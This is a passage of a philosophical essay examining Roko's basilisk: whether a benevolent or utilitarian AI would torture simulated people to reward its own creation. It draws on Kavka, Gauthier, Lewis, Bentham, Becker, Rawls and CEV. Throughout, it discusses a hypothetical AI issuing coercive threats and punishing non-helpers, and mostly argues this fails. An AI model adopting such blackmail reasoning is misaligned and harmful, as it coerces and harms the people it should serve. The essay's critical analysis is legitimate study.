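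The threat would also frighten many simulated people. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* calculates that if there were 63 billion simulated humans and 7 billion apparently real ones, each should be 90 per cent confident of being simulated. That is nine copies for every original, so to make the 1,000 people who would help equally uncertain, the AI would have to create 9,000 frightened copies. If it predicted perfectly, the copies would all give in and it would punish none of them, but it would still have frightened them.

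A person might also be a model that the AI is running to find out whether threats work on him. In that case, his best option is to refuse, because that shows the AI that it would gain nothing by threatening him. RationalWiki's article therefore recommends ignoring the threat and acting as if you were already in a simulation.

The AI also can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation itself. Greene imagines a computer scientist called Margaret who is about to run millions of simulations of her own past. She has more reason to think that she is in one if she decides to run them than if she decides not to. An AI about to simulate its donors is in a similar position, and RationalWiki's article suggests that it might be in a test of whether it would torture them. This gives it only a weak reason for restraint because, as a commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* points out, it might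 equally fear punishment for failing to punish. It has no obvious way to tell what its own simulators want.

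## Can a good agent adopt a threat that it would be wrong to carry out?

Suppose people could tell what the AI would do, and enough of them would give more because of it. The AI would still be threatening to torture people once torturing them could no longer change anything. Philosophers argued about threats like this during the Cold War, when governments tried to prevent nuclear attacks by preparing to answer them with massacres.

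### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation can't bluff because it fears that leaks or spies would expose the bluff. If the enemy destroyed it anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to wipe out the human race. The nation therefore has a strong reason to intend to retaliate, even though it would have an overwhelming reason not to do so if the threat failed.

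Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and gives four conditions for it. Roko's AI doesn't fit them well.

| Kavka's condition | Nation N | Roko's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an extremely harmful and unjust offence probably requires a real intention to harm innocent people | Spies would expose a bluff | Most people couldn't tell a bluff from a real threat |
| The intention would very likely prevent the offence | N is confident that it would | Many people would ignore it |
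| The threatened harm is about as large as the harm of the offence, or smaller | Either strike would kill millions | Torturing 1,000 people is a small harm beside human extinction, but a huge one beside a missing donation |
| There would be conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat | It would kill innocent people | It would cause terrible pain and couldn't change the past |

Kavka thought few real situations would meet all four conditions, mainly because bluffing is usually a promising alternative. But if one did, he thought it could be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out.

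Most people assume that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. A man who plans a murder, and fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. But N's intention is meant to prevent the attack that would lead N to act on it. If it works, it saves N and harms nobody. Kavka thinks that moral judgements of an intention must consider its effects on other people, even if nobody ever acts on it.

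He also argues that a rational and good agent can't form this intention. Suppose N's president knows she would have conclusive moral reasons not to strike back. If she doesn't treat them as conclusive, she isn't good. If she does but would strike back anyway, she isn't rational. She can swear to do it, but she won't really intend to. Kavka calls such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful president who didn't care about bystanders could form the intention easily.

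The good president may therefore have to corrupt herself. For example, she could undergo re-education in the hope of coming to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka thinks this could be the right thing to do, although people normally consider it vile to make oneself worse on purpose. He compares three people who face this choice: one who refuses and lets the disaster happen, one who succeeds in corrupting himself, and one who sincerely tries but is too good to manage it. Kavka suspects that we admire the third most.

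A Friendly AI is supposed to be rational and good. If Kavka is right, it can't intend to torture people while knowing it would be wrong. It would have to become less good before it could form that intention.

Kavka's case for forming the intention also assumes that people should do whatever is most useful when this would prevent an enormous harm involving serious injustice. He doesn't extend this assumption to producing benefits, because he finds it highly questionable to do one person a serious injustice to benefit others. The AI therefore couldn't use his argument to justify torture for the sake of 10³⁸ possible lives, though it might try to use it for the sake of the 8 billion people already alive.

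To satisfy people who think that some acts are always wrong, Kavka adds that the risk of doing such an act must be small. N can hope that its threat will work, so that it never has to fire. But by 2060 the man with the boat has already ignored the AI's threat, so carrying out the policy means torturing him.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, found a similar difficulty in a case with no victims. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. In the version that Somers (2010) quotes in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, the money will be in your bank account hours before the time to drink.

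Many people would accept a day's illness for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or have failed to get it, so drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you know tonight that you'll see no reason to drink it tomorrow, it's hard to see how you can sincerely intend to.

The AI in 2060 is in a similar position. It already has its prize, its own existence, and punishing people is like drinking the toxin, except that other people would suffer the effects.

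### Does a good intention justify the act?

The philosopher David Gauthier thought you should drink the toxin. He had defended nuclear deterrence in a similar way in a 1984 paper. According to *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991), Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it, even when forming the intention serves your aims but acting on it doesn't.

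Gauthier (1994) supports this in *Assure and Threaten* with a variation on the toxin puzzle. Suppose you could convince the billionaire only by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. Gauthier thinks $1 million would be worth both the miserable night and the day's illness. If you could get the same money just by deciding to drink, you would avoid the night on the couch, so he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

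If Gauthier's 1984 view is correct, and it was rational for the AI to adopt a punishment policy, it would also be rational for the AI to torture the man with the boat. But Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence in the 1994 paper, because he had come to think that threats differ from promises.

In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets his neighbour to help with his harvest by promising to help with hers a week later. He is about to retire to Florida, so he could break the promise without suffering for it. But even if he keeps it, he is better off than if he had never made it, because without the promise he would have had to harvest alone. In another example, two neighbours maintain a lane together, and one threatens to let it fall into ruin if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first neighbour without a usable lane, so he would have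 been better off making no threat and doing all the work himself. Gauthier concluded that it can be rational to keep a costly promise, but that it is normally irrational to carry out a single threat that has failed.

He made an exception for threats that belong to a general policy. A firm might lose money by retaliating against one competitor that cut prices, but still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliating. The exception doesn't cover a threat if the damage from carrying it out would outweigh everything the policy could gain. That limit might not rule out torturing 1,000 people if the AI's policy had made an enormous future possible.

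But the AI would have to believe that the policy had left it better off. Suppose the policy raised the AI's chance of existing from 50 to 51 per cent. Once the AI exists, there is about a 98 per cent chance that it would have existed without the policy. An AI that valued the future highly enough might still think the policy worthwhile on average, but it would then be torturing people because of a threat that had very probably made no difference.

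Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to act on it. Forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different actions, so Lewis thinks it is consistent to approve of the first and condemn the second. His view implies that even if it had been right to create an AI that would punish people, the AI would be wrong to punish them.

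Lewis also considers the people who operate nuclear missiles, who may be protecting their country in the best way possible but are also ready to kill huge numbers of people purely for revenge. He thinks that such a person is a strange mixture of good and evil, and that nobody needs a single verdict on him unless there is a last judgement. But people deciding whether to switch on an AI do need a single verdict, because they can't switch on the good parts of its character without the bad.

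He condemns this revenge partly because it would mostly harm the wrong people, who themselves lived in fear of the enemy's rulers. If a copy isn't the original person, torturing it wouldn't punish the original at all.

Lewis compares the paradox of deterrence to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other people's souls in return for yours. If you accept, you seem to become both a hero and a damned soul who hates God. Lewis thinks a Christian should reply that the case is bogus, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. He says the paradox of deterrence is also bogus when people apply it to actual nuclear policy. Someone could likewise accept Kavka's reasoning about N and deny that it applies to Roko's AI.

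Derek Parfit also separates the value of having a disposition from the rationality of acting on it. He gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) and returns to it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001). Two people live on a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to behave. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim can stay free only by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and he does. The bully then briefly forgets that the victim ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut.

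Parfit thinks the victim was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but would be irrational to ignore a threat and die for a coconut. Similarly, an AI might have had a good reason to make itself vengeful, but that wouldn't make its revenge rational.

### Who could make the commitment?

The nation N exists when it needs its threat to work, so its president can form an intention on Monday that prevents an attack on Tuesday. Roko's AI needs people to give money in 2045, but it can't intend anything until 2060. Kavka's argument for forming the intention relies on how the intention affects other people, and by 2060 those people have already made their choices. Gauthier's early view doesn't apply either, because the AI made no threat in 2045 that it would have to honour in 2060.

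A good agent would need somebody else to make the commitment for it. Kavka notes that a defender whose threats nobody believes can hand control to somebody known to want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. The AI could be such a machine, but only its designers could build it that way. They could announce their plan in 2045 and let people inspect the code, so donors wouldn't need to predict how a superintelligence would behave from a description on a blog.

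Benevolent designers might consider such a threat if they needed money to prevent a catastrophe. But even if they thought fear would bring in more money than it drove away, they would have trouble making the threat believable. By the night before the launch in 2060, they have received all the donations they will ever get. Deleting the punishment code would lose them no money and would save 1,000 people from torture. They are like someone who already has $1 million in the bank and a vial of toxin on the table. If they are benevolent, they will delete the code, and donors in 2045 can foresee this.

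The designers could try to prevent anyone from changing the code for 15 years. But they wouldn't yet know how to build the AI, and the locked code might contain mistakes they could no longer fix. For example, the AI might punish the wrong people or never stop punishing people.

The designers would also be giving a system that might control the whole future a desire to hurt people, or at least an instruction to do it. That would endanger the future they were trying to protect, in order to carry out a threat that could no longer raise any money.

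### Would the AI keep the commitment?

Suppose the designers launch the AI with the punishment code still in place, and the AI can rewrite itself. Kavka thinks it might be wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform. If N's leaders already have the wicked intention to retaliate, giving it up could invite an attack in the future. But the AI's threat has already had whatever effect it will have on donors, so the AI can give it up without making its own creation any less likely in the ordinary causal sense.

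Whether the AI keeps its commitment to punish people may depend on how the designers built that commitment. If the AI has benevolent values and a separate instruction to punish people, its values give it a reason to remove the instruction. If the designers gave it a desire to punish people, it might want to keep that desire, as a vengeful man might refuse a pill that would make him forgiving.

Lewis considers a similar problem. To give yourself an intention, you may have to give yourself a desire that would move you to act on it. Acting on the intention would then seem rational because it would satisfy the desire. Lewis replies that if the desire doesn't fit with the rest of what you want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense. An implanted desire to torture people would conflict in this way with a benevolent AI's other desires.

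The designers could make the desire so strong that the AI always protected it. But then they would have built an AI that wanted to torture people as an end in itself, and it would be hard to call that AI benevolent.

### Does a policy-based agent escape the paradox?

A policy-based AI might not need anyone to make a commitment for it, because in 2060 it would follow whichever rule would have had the best results. In the toxin puzzle, a policy-based agent drinks, because a rule of drinking brings $1 million and a day's illness, while a rule of not drinking brings neither. The same reasoning settles what it intends at midnight and what it does the next day, so it doesn't have to trick itself into an intention that it will later reject.

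Lewis distinguishes the paradox about serving one's aims from the paradox about morality. A policy-based agent can escape the first, but its decision theory doesn't tell it what to value. If it thinks torture is always wrong, it will reject any policy that includes torture. If it thinks torture is acceptable when the benefits are large enough, it may adopt such a policy and carry it out. In that case, it avoids the moral paradox only because it doesn't think carrying out the policy is wrong.

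A policy-based AI also can't excuse itself on the grounds that it only intends to torture people and will probably never have to. When it chooses a policy, it chooses what happens to the people who ignore the threat as well as to those who give in. If it knows that 99,000 people will ignore the threat, adopting the policy means choosing to torture them.

Gauthier's later view differs from the policy-based theories on what to do when a commitment turns out badly. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to a farmer. Exchanging help with his neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to him and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing. That averages 6.4, so he would like to promise to help her. But if he would break his promise whenever he was unlucky, she would get 10 only 80 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 8. She can get 9 by working alone, so she refuses.

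An agent who keeps his promises even when he is unlucky can get help from others. Gauthier allows for this by treating the promise as part of a general policy, but still requires the agent to be better off than if he had never had the policy. Some policy-based agents, called updateless agents, judge a policy by how good it looked before they learned how things turned out. This makes their promises more reliable, but it can also make them carry out threats they know have failed.

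### Commitment races

If early commitments are useful, agents may rush to make them before they have thought enough. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this risk for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether those consequences come from a threat. It calls these agents bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats.

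Kokotajlo compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel can force the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. An AI could make a similar commitment by altering its own code. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but had no way to make herself carry out the threat.

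In these races, an agent commits first if it makes its commitment before learning about the other's, even if it came into existence later. An AI created in 2060 might therefore try to commit before people in 2045 do by adopting a punishment policy before it looks at how they behaved. Kokotajlo worries that even an AI with good values could make a terrible commitment this way. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and they end up at war.

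That could lead a benevolent AI to punish people by mistake. But the pressure to commit early comes from other agents who can observe the commitment and respond to it. Kokotajlo says bluffing is impossible in the acausal races he has in mind, because many others are observing the agent's thoughts. The man with the boat couldn't observe the AI's thoughts. He made his choice in 2045 without knowing the AI's policy, and he can't change that choice now.

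Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when somebody appears to be committed. His own policy is to accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the person making it gains nothing, and he thought this would work however early that person had committed to the demand. He also said he wouldn't try to work out how to threaten that person in return. If agents don't reward commitments to unfair demands, nobody has a reason to rush to commit.

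Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that the problem has a good solution, even in theory. He had thought about it since 2009 without making much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he didn't know how either.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence could resist influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Even if the proposal worked, a Friendly AI would have difficulty following it with humans, because the AI would have to learn a great deal about people to know what they value.

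## Would a utilitarian AI choose torture as its incentive?

Roko admitted that the punishment he imagined would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian". The worried LessWrong user's *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes the trade as better lives for many people in exchange for "a few victims of torture". According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky had argued on LessWrong that one should torture one person for 50 years if this kept specks of dust out of enough other people's eyes. Anyone who accepts this argument can't reject the basilisk merely because it involves torture.

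But a utilitarian also has to ask whether the torture would do enough good, and whether something less cruel would work as well. Bentham asked both questions about every punishment. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he starts from the premise that "all punishment in itself is evil", so it is right only if it prevents something worse. He concludes that nobody should punish where punishment would be groundless, inefficacious, unprofitable or needless.

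### Bentham's four cases

Punishment is groundless if the act did no net harm, and the man who bought a boat in 2045 may have done none. If the people asking for his money were rushing to build an AI they couldn't control, he benefited everyone by refusing.

Bentham adds that punishment would be groundless if the victims of an offence were certain to receive adequate compensation. He thought nobody could guarantee this in practice, so he accepted the prospect of compensation only as a reason for a milder penalty. An AI that can restore the dead comes much closer to guaranteeing compensation than any court. But it can't compensate anyone if nobody builds it, so the man may still have done harm by making it less likely to be built.

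Bentham calls punishment inefficacious if it can't prevent the act. His examples include a law that the people it covers have never heard of and a law that comes into force after the act. If a parliament bans boats in 2060 and jails a man for one he bought in 2045, the ban can't have discouraged him from buying it. Roko's AI has both problems, because in 2045 it doesn't exist and has announced no rules.

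Bentham expects lawmakers to do whatever is necessary to make sure everyone subject to a law knows when it applies. A defender of the basilisk could reply that Alice can work out Bob's rule from his code without an announcement, but leaving people to deduce the law from a deleted blog post falls well short of Bentham's standard. He also exempts people from punishment if they acted on a false belief and the act would have been harmless had the belief been true. Someone who didn't donate because he sincerely thought the Institute's research was worthless would have this excuse.

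For a utilitarian, punishment is not worthwhile if it does more harm than it prevents. Bentham counts the frustration of people who obey, the fear of those who have disobeyed, the pain of those who are punished, and the distress of everyone connected with them. In the basilisk's case, the harms include not only the torture itself but also donors giving up things they need, readers losing sleep, and the distress of the victims' families.

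The harm of a missing donation could also be very large. RationalWiki's article reports that the Institute once claimed to save eight lives for every dollar it received. At that rate, the $50,000 the man spent on a boat could have saved 400,000 lives. The earlier example counted torturing one person as equal to losing a million good lives, so torturing him would still do more harm than it prevented. A punishment a third as bad would be worthwhile if it would have made him donate the money. Counting the 10³⁸ possible lives can make the harm of a missing donation larger still, so this test alone can't rule out torture.

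Bentham notes that special circumstances can make a normally useful punishment unprofitable, such as a very large number of offenders or public hatred of the penalty. Offenders would be numerous here, because nearly everyone who has heard of Roko's argument has failed to give away all their spare income. In a later chapter, *Of the Properties to Be Given to a Lot of Punishment*, he warns that people who dislike a punishment will stop helping to enforce the law and may start to obstruct it, which in an extreme case could mean forming a violent mob.

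Punishment is needless if a less harmful method would work as well. Bentham's example is teaching people instead of frightening them, and he thinks "the pen is the proper weapon" against harmful opinions. Many people who give nothing to reduce existential risk doubt that the risk is serious or that their money would help. Explaining the evidence might change their minds, and people alive in 2045 can do that without the AI. Explanation wouldn't work on someone who already agreed and still preferred the boat. Roko's threat was aimed at such people, so the AI would need some other incentive to influence them.

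### Real and apparent punishment

Bentham distinguishes the punishment people expect, which he calls apparent, from the punishment someone suffers, which he calls real. The apparent punishment deters people, while the real punishment "does all the mischief". In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he says that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people just as well, it would be folly or cruelty to hang him in person. Courts punish real people largely because the public would notice if they didn't.

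The donors of 2045 can't see what the AI does in 2060. They form their idea of it from Roko's post and its retellings. Bentham imagines a state that punishes every offender in secret. The offenders would suffer as much as ever, but the state would achieve nothing beyond reforming or disabling a few of them. Torture by Roko's AI would likewise have no effect on the donors.

Bentham therefore reaches much the same answer as the argument about bluffing, but he does so by weighing harms and needs no theory about predictors. He also insists that offenders are members of the community and that their welfare matters as much as anyone else's, so a utilitarian AI couldn't ignore the man's pain on the grounds that he had brought it on himself.

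### The case for a severe penalty

Economists have a better argument for severity. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. A would-be offender therefore considers both the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it.

Suppose a man who is indifferent to risk would gain $1,000 from an offence. A 50 per cent chance of a $2,000 fine cancels the gain, and so does a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 fine. Catching one offender in 100 costs the police much less than catching half of them, so the government can save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. Becker wanted to find the combination of penalty and probability that costs society least overall, as Fleury explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (2019).

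Donors have good reason to doubt that the AI will punish them, and a severe penalty might make up for their doubt. Suppose that giving up his boat would be as bad for the man as losing a year of good life, and that he thinks his chance of punishment is one in a million. To change his mind, the AI would have to threaten something as bad as losing a million years of good life. Prolonged torture might be severe enough, but a fine wouldn't be.

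However, the government in Becker's model saves money because catching people is expensive. An AI that can simulate everyone accurately could easily identify everyone who kept their money. Torturing one person for 1,000 years instead of 1,000 people for a year each also wouldn't reduce suffering.

The argument also assumes that people know about the penalty and believe in it. An offender can look up the fine and may have a rough idea of how often the police catch people. If the government doubles the fine, he has no particular reason to think the police will catch him half as often. But the worse the punishment, the less likely a benevolent AI is to inflict it. Someone might see a one in 1,000 chance of a penalty as bad as losing 100 years, and a one in a billion chance of torture as bad as losing a million years. His expected loss is then a tenth of a year from the milder penalty and a thousandth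 of a year from the torture.

Torture could be the stronger threat with different numbers, because a long enough sentence will outweigh the man's doubt if that doubt stays fixed. But the AI has told him nothing about the sentence, so he is responding to whatever length he imagines, and the AI can't increase his fear in 2045 by torturing him for longer in 2060.

Severity may also matter less to people than the calculation assumes. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly think changing the chance of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained this. If they are right and donors respond the same way, a remote chance of something terrible would be a poor way to influence donors.

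### Rewards and withheld restoration

The AI's leverage over a donor is the difference between what he expects if he helps and what he expects if he doesn't. Suppose it will restore everyone and give each person the 1,400 years that Bostrom estimated. The donor gets 1,400 years whether he gives his money or buys a boat with it, so the AI has no leverage. To gain some, it must treat helpers better or everyone else worse.

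| Policy | What helpers get | What non-helpers get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everyone equally | 1,400 years | 1,400 years | No leverage |
| Reward helpers | 1,500 years | 1,400 years | Resources for the extra years |
| Restore non-helpers later | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, starting ten years later | Their families wait for them |
| Never restore non-helpers | 1,400 years | Nothing | 1,400 years of life for each of them |
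| Torture non-helpers | 1,400 years | Something much worse than death | The torture |

To a utilitarian, rewarding someone with an extra century of happy life is good in itself, while torture uses resources to make things worse. Rewards may take more resources than threats, because the AI has to reward everyone who helps, while a threat that always works never has to be carried out. If 99,000 out of 100,000 people helped, the AI would have to reward 99,000 people but punish only 1,000. The drawback of the rewards is that other people could have used the same resources.

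People might also find it easier to believe that a benevolent AI would thank its supporters than that it would torture everyone else, and a reward gives nobody a reason to stop the project. But the incentive might not be very powerful, since a man who already expects 1,400 good years may not give up his boat for another 100. By 2060 the AI also has no more need to reward its supporters than to punish anybody. If donors can't tell whether it will reward them, its real policy makes no difference to their donations. If the AI wrongly thinks its policy does matter and rewards them, some people get longer lives than necessary, whereas the same mistake with torture would be horrific.

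Restoring non-helpers late is a weak penalty because the dead don't experience the wait. But if the man had died in 2055 and his wife were still alive, she would have to live without him for ten more years, and she might have given the AI's builders everything she had.

Never restoring him is a much stronger threat. If the boat is worth one year of life to him, he should give it up once he thinks there is more than a one in 1,400 chance that keeping it will prevent his restoration. Each person the AI excluded would lose one good life, while each person it tortured in the earlier example would suffer the equivalent of losing a million good lives. So if exclusion would persuade the donors, torture is needless in Bentham's sense. Torture would work better only on people who thought punishment so unlikely that losing 1,400 years didn't worry them, and those people are hardly responding to what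 the AI would really do.

The difficulty is that a benevolent AI wants to restore everyone. By 2060 the man's money can no longer help the AI, and leaving him dead because he never donated would waste 1,400 good years.

Many people think that letting someone die is less bad than killing him. This view makes exclusion a little easier to defend, but it also makes the objection to torture even stronger. A strict utilitarian can't draw this distinction, because to a utilitarian a life lost through inaction counts just as much as one lost through killing.

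Withholding rescue would be easier to justify if the AI couldn't restore everyone. A hospital with one kidney and two equally sick patients might give it to the one who had registered as a donor. The same number of people would live either way, and the rule might encourage others to register. But an AI that can restore everyone doesn't have to choose between people, except perhaps when deciding whom to wake first.

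### AIs that reward their own creation

A LessWrong writer recently argued, through a story set in 2028, that AIs offering rewards are more likely to exist than the basilisk. In the story, a researcher questions a superintelligence that its makers have kept isolated. The argument begins with an objection to Pascal's wager, that an opposite being is just as easy to imagine. Roko had accepted this objection by 2020. The writer answers that an AI that gives people a reason to build it is more likely to exist than one that gives them a reason not to.

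The writer expects mild incentives to be more common than horrible ones. People can talk openly about a reward and work towards it together, whereas the basilisk makes some people ill, and others refuse to think about it. Torturing someone for 100,000 years also takes about 1,000 times the resources of torturing them for 100 years. The writer also claims that most people would rather face a 0.05 per cent chance of 100,000 years of punishment than a 50 per cent chance of 100 years, although both average 50 years. The writer gives no evidence for this, but if true, it fits the view Becker found common among people with judicial experience, that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity.

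In the writer's scheme, the AI simulates many different civilisations that are about to build a superintelligence, so it doesn't have to recreate its own donors. It rewards the civilisations that build an AI with the same policy. Since none of them can tell whether they are simulated, they all have a reason to build one.

Each civilisation in this scheme rewards the people it simulates because it hopes that somebody is simulating it and will reward it in turn. But the civilisation at the top, which nobody is simulating, gets nothing in return. In the story itself, when the researcher suggests that humanity could promise a good life to simulated copies of itself, the AI objects that people would have no reason to keep the promise once they learned that they weren't simulated. The same objection applies to the civilisation at the top, unless it had made its AI's policy impossible to change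 before it found out that nobody was simulating it.

The writer's claim that AIs offering rewards are likelier to exist is also weaker than it looks. Offering a reward makes an AI likelier to exist only if people build it because of the offer. The builders could write a reward for themselves into its code, but that is ordinary self-interest and requires no simulations. Everyone else has to guess whether the AI would reward them. Even if an AI that rewards its helpers were twice as likely as one that punishes them, both might be very unlikely, with chances of, say, two in a billion and one in a billion.

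Nothing in the argument supports torture by a benevolent AI. The writer thinks a rational agent trying to help people wouldn't hurt them for no benefit, and advises people to build an AI that honestly pursues human values, putting safety far ahead of speed. Most of the people who would face punishment in Roko's argument were already trying to do that.

### Telishment

The utilitarian objections to torture so far depend on its results, which worries critics of utilitarianism because the results could have been different. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, quotes an example from the philosopher E. F. Carritt. A very cruel crime is spreading and the police can't catch anybody. If they framed and hanged an innocent man, that might deter the real criminals. It seems a utilitarian would have to approve. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present the problem as three claims that can't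 all be true: the state ought to maximise welfare, it ought never to punish someone it knows is innocent, and punishing such a person would sometimes maximise welfare.

Rawls replied that Carritt had described one act but not the institution that would carry it out. Somebody would need the authority to frame innocent people whenever it seemed useful. Rawls called this institution "telishment." Nobody could easily check whether officials were abusing their power. People would never know whether a convicted man was guilty, and would worry that they might be next. Rawls thought a utilitarian who considered all this would almost certainly reject telishment.

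A superintelligence might avoid some of these dangers by never abusing its power, never framing anyone by mistake, and keeping the secret perfectly. Other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether utilitarian considerations would definitely lead people to reject telishment, and the answer is less obvious when the official is this capable. But hanging Carritt's innocent man deters criminals because they hear about it. The donors of 2045 never hear what the AI did in 2060, so even a utilitarian who would hang the innocent man has no similar reason to torture the man with the boat.

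On Rawls's definition, punishment requires a trial and a law that already existed at the time of the offence and clearly stated the offence and its penalty. The man with the boat kept his money, but he broke no such law. If the AI tortures a copy of him that is really a new person, it hurts somebody who never did anything, which is very close to telishment.

Allan (2020), in *John Rawls*, treats Rawls's essay as a stronger version of rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their results. That view doesn't automatically protect the man. Rawls says that a legislator asks which laws will benefit society, while a judge asks whether the accused broke the law. An AI might similarly claim that its rule was justified because it produced donations, and that in 2060 it was only applying the rule.

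But the rule would have to produce those donations. Rawls compares punishment to a system of prices, which influences people by making some acts cost more than others. He thinks an institution for punishing the innocent would be about as pointless as prices that changed randomly every day. A rule that nobody announced has a similar fault, because people can't respond to a penalty they don't know about.

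Other critics would add rights to utilitarianism. In the version Rawls describes, society should seek the greatest benefit it can achieve without violating anyone's rights. An AI that accepted this limit wouldn't torture the man even if torture would work. It would also have to refuse if torturing one person were the only way to save 8 billion, which many people would find hard to accept.

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reports that Yudkowsky denied that Roko's AI could be called either "friendly" or "utilitarian", because torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. That is a good reason not to call it Friendly but a weaker reason not to call it utilitarian, since a strict utilitarian would use torture if the benefits were large enough and nothing kinder would achieve them. An AI that would refuse even then would need some value besides total welfare.

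## Could an AI built from humanity's own wishes want to punish?

An AI that tortured people for keeping their money would, by definition, not be Friendly. But calling an AI Friendly doesn't prevent it from punishing people, so the people building one need to know whether their method could produce an AI that does.

A Friendly AI is defined as one that promotes what humans value, so the definition rules out torture only if human values do. If people thought about it as carefully as possible and still wanted some wrongdoers to suffer, an AI faithful to their values might make those wrongdoers suffer.

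Roko wanted the Institute to drop a particular method, CEV. He thought a CEV-based AI would punish people to influence them. It might also punish them because it would get its values from people, and many people want revenge.

### How CEV is meant to work

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

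The AI would model the minds of people now alive and predict what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. It would also consider the kind of people they wish they were and how they would influence one another as they grew wiser. The predictions could be approximate. The AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree about something, without knowing what any particular person would say.

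Predictions of a person's future wishes can be a poor guide to what he wants. The wishes may be unpredictable, contradictory, or so unlike his present wishes that he couldn't understand them without a long education. Yudkowsky calls these problems spread, muddle and distance.

The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so a simple majority wouldn't settle the matter. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. Where people don't agree, the AI should leave the matter alone, according to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. For example, the AI should save everyone from being killed by a rogue AI, but not choose their pizza toppings.

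Under these rules, people who strongly opposed torture would be hard to overrule. But Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules within two days. He meant CEV to be a starting procedure for working out what people wanted to replace it with, and he worried that requiring so much agreement would make a bad first version too hard to improve. He kept the rules as something people might choose later, so the first version might not include them.

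Yudkowsky's proposal includes other safeguards. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI would ask a programmer for help or shut itself down instead of guessing. The programmers could also stop the project before the final launch, but they couldn't adjust its conclusions to suit themselves.

The AI's builders might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. The job would be hard because even a good future would contain things that shocked the judge. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress. A judge who saw the AI punishing people would have to decide whether the procedure had gone wrong or whether wiser people had good reasons for the punishment.

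Yudkowsky could have added a rule against torture, but he declined to write any list of rights into the first version. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway.

### Would people still want revenge if they knew better?

In a Reddit comment quoted in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky said his angry reply to Roko didn't mean he believed CEV-based agents would torture people who had heard of the idea.

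Another of Yudkowsky's examples from 2004 suggests why a wish for revenge might not survive extrapolation. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI reads Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

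Arbital gives a similar example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, the family in *Romeo and Juliet*. A long talk about what revenge does to civilisations might persuade him to give it up.

But Fred's wish disappears because it conflicts with his other beliefs, and not everyone who wants wrongdoers to suffer has such a conflict. A woman may believe, without hating anyone, that murderers deserve to suffer. She might discover more murders if she learned more, and she might become more determined to see justice done if she became more like the person she wished to be.

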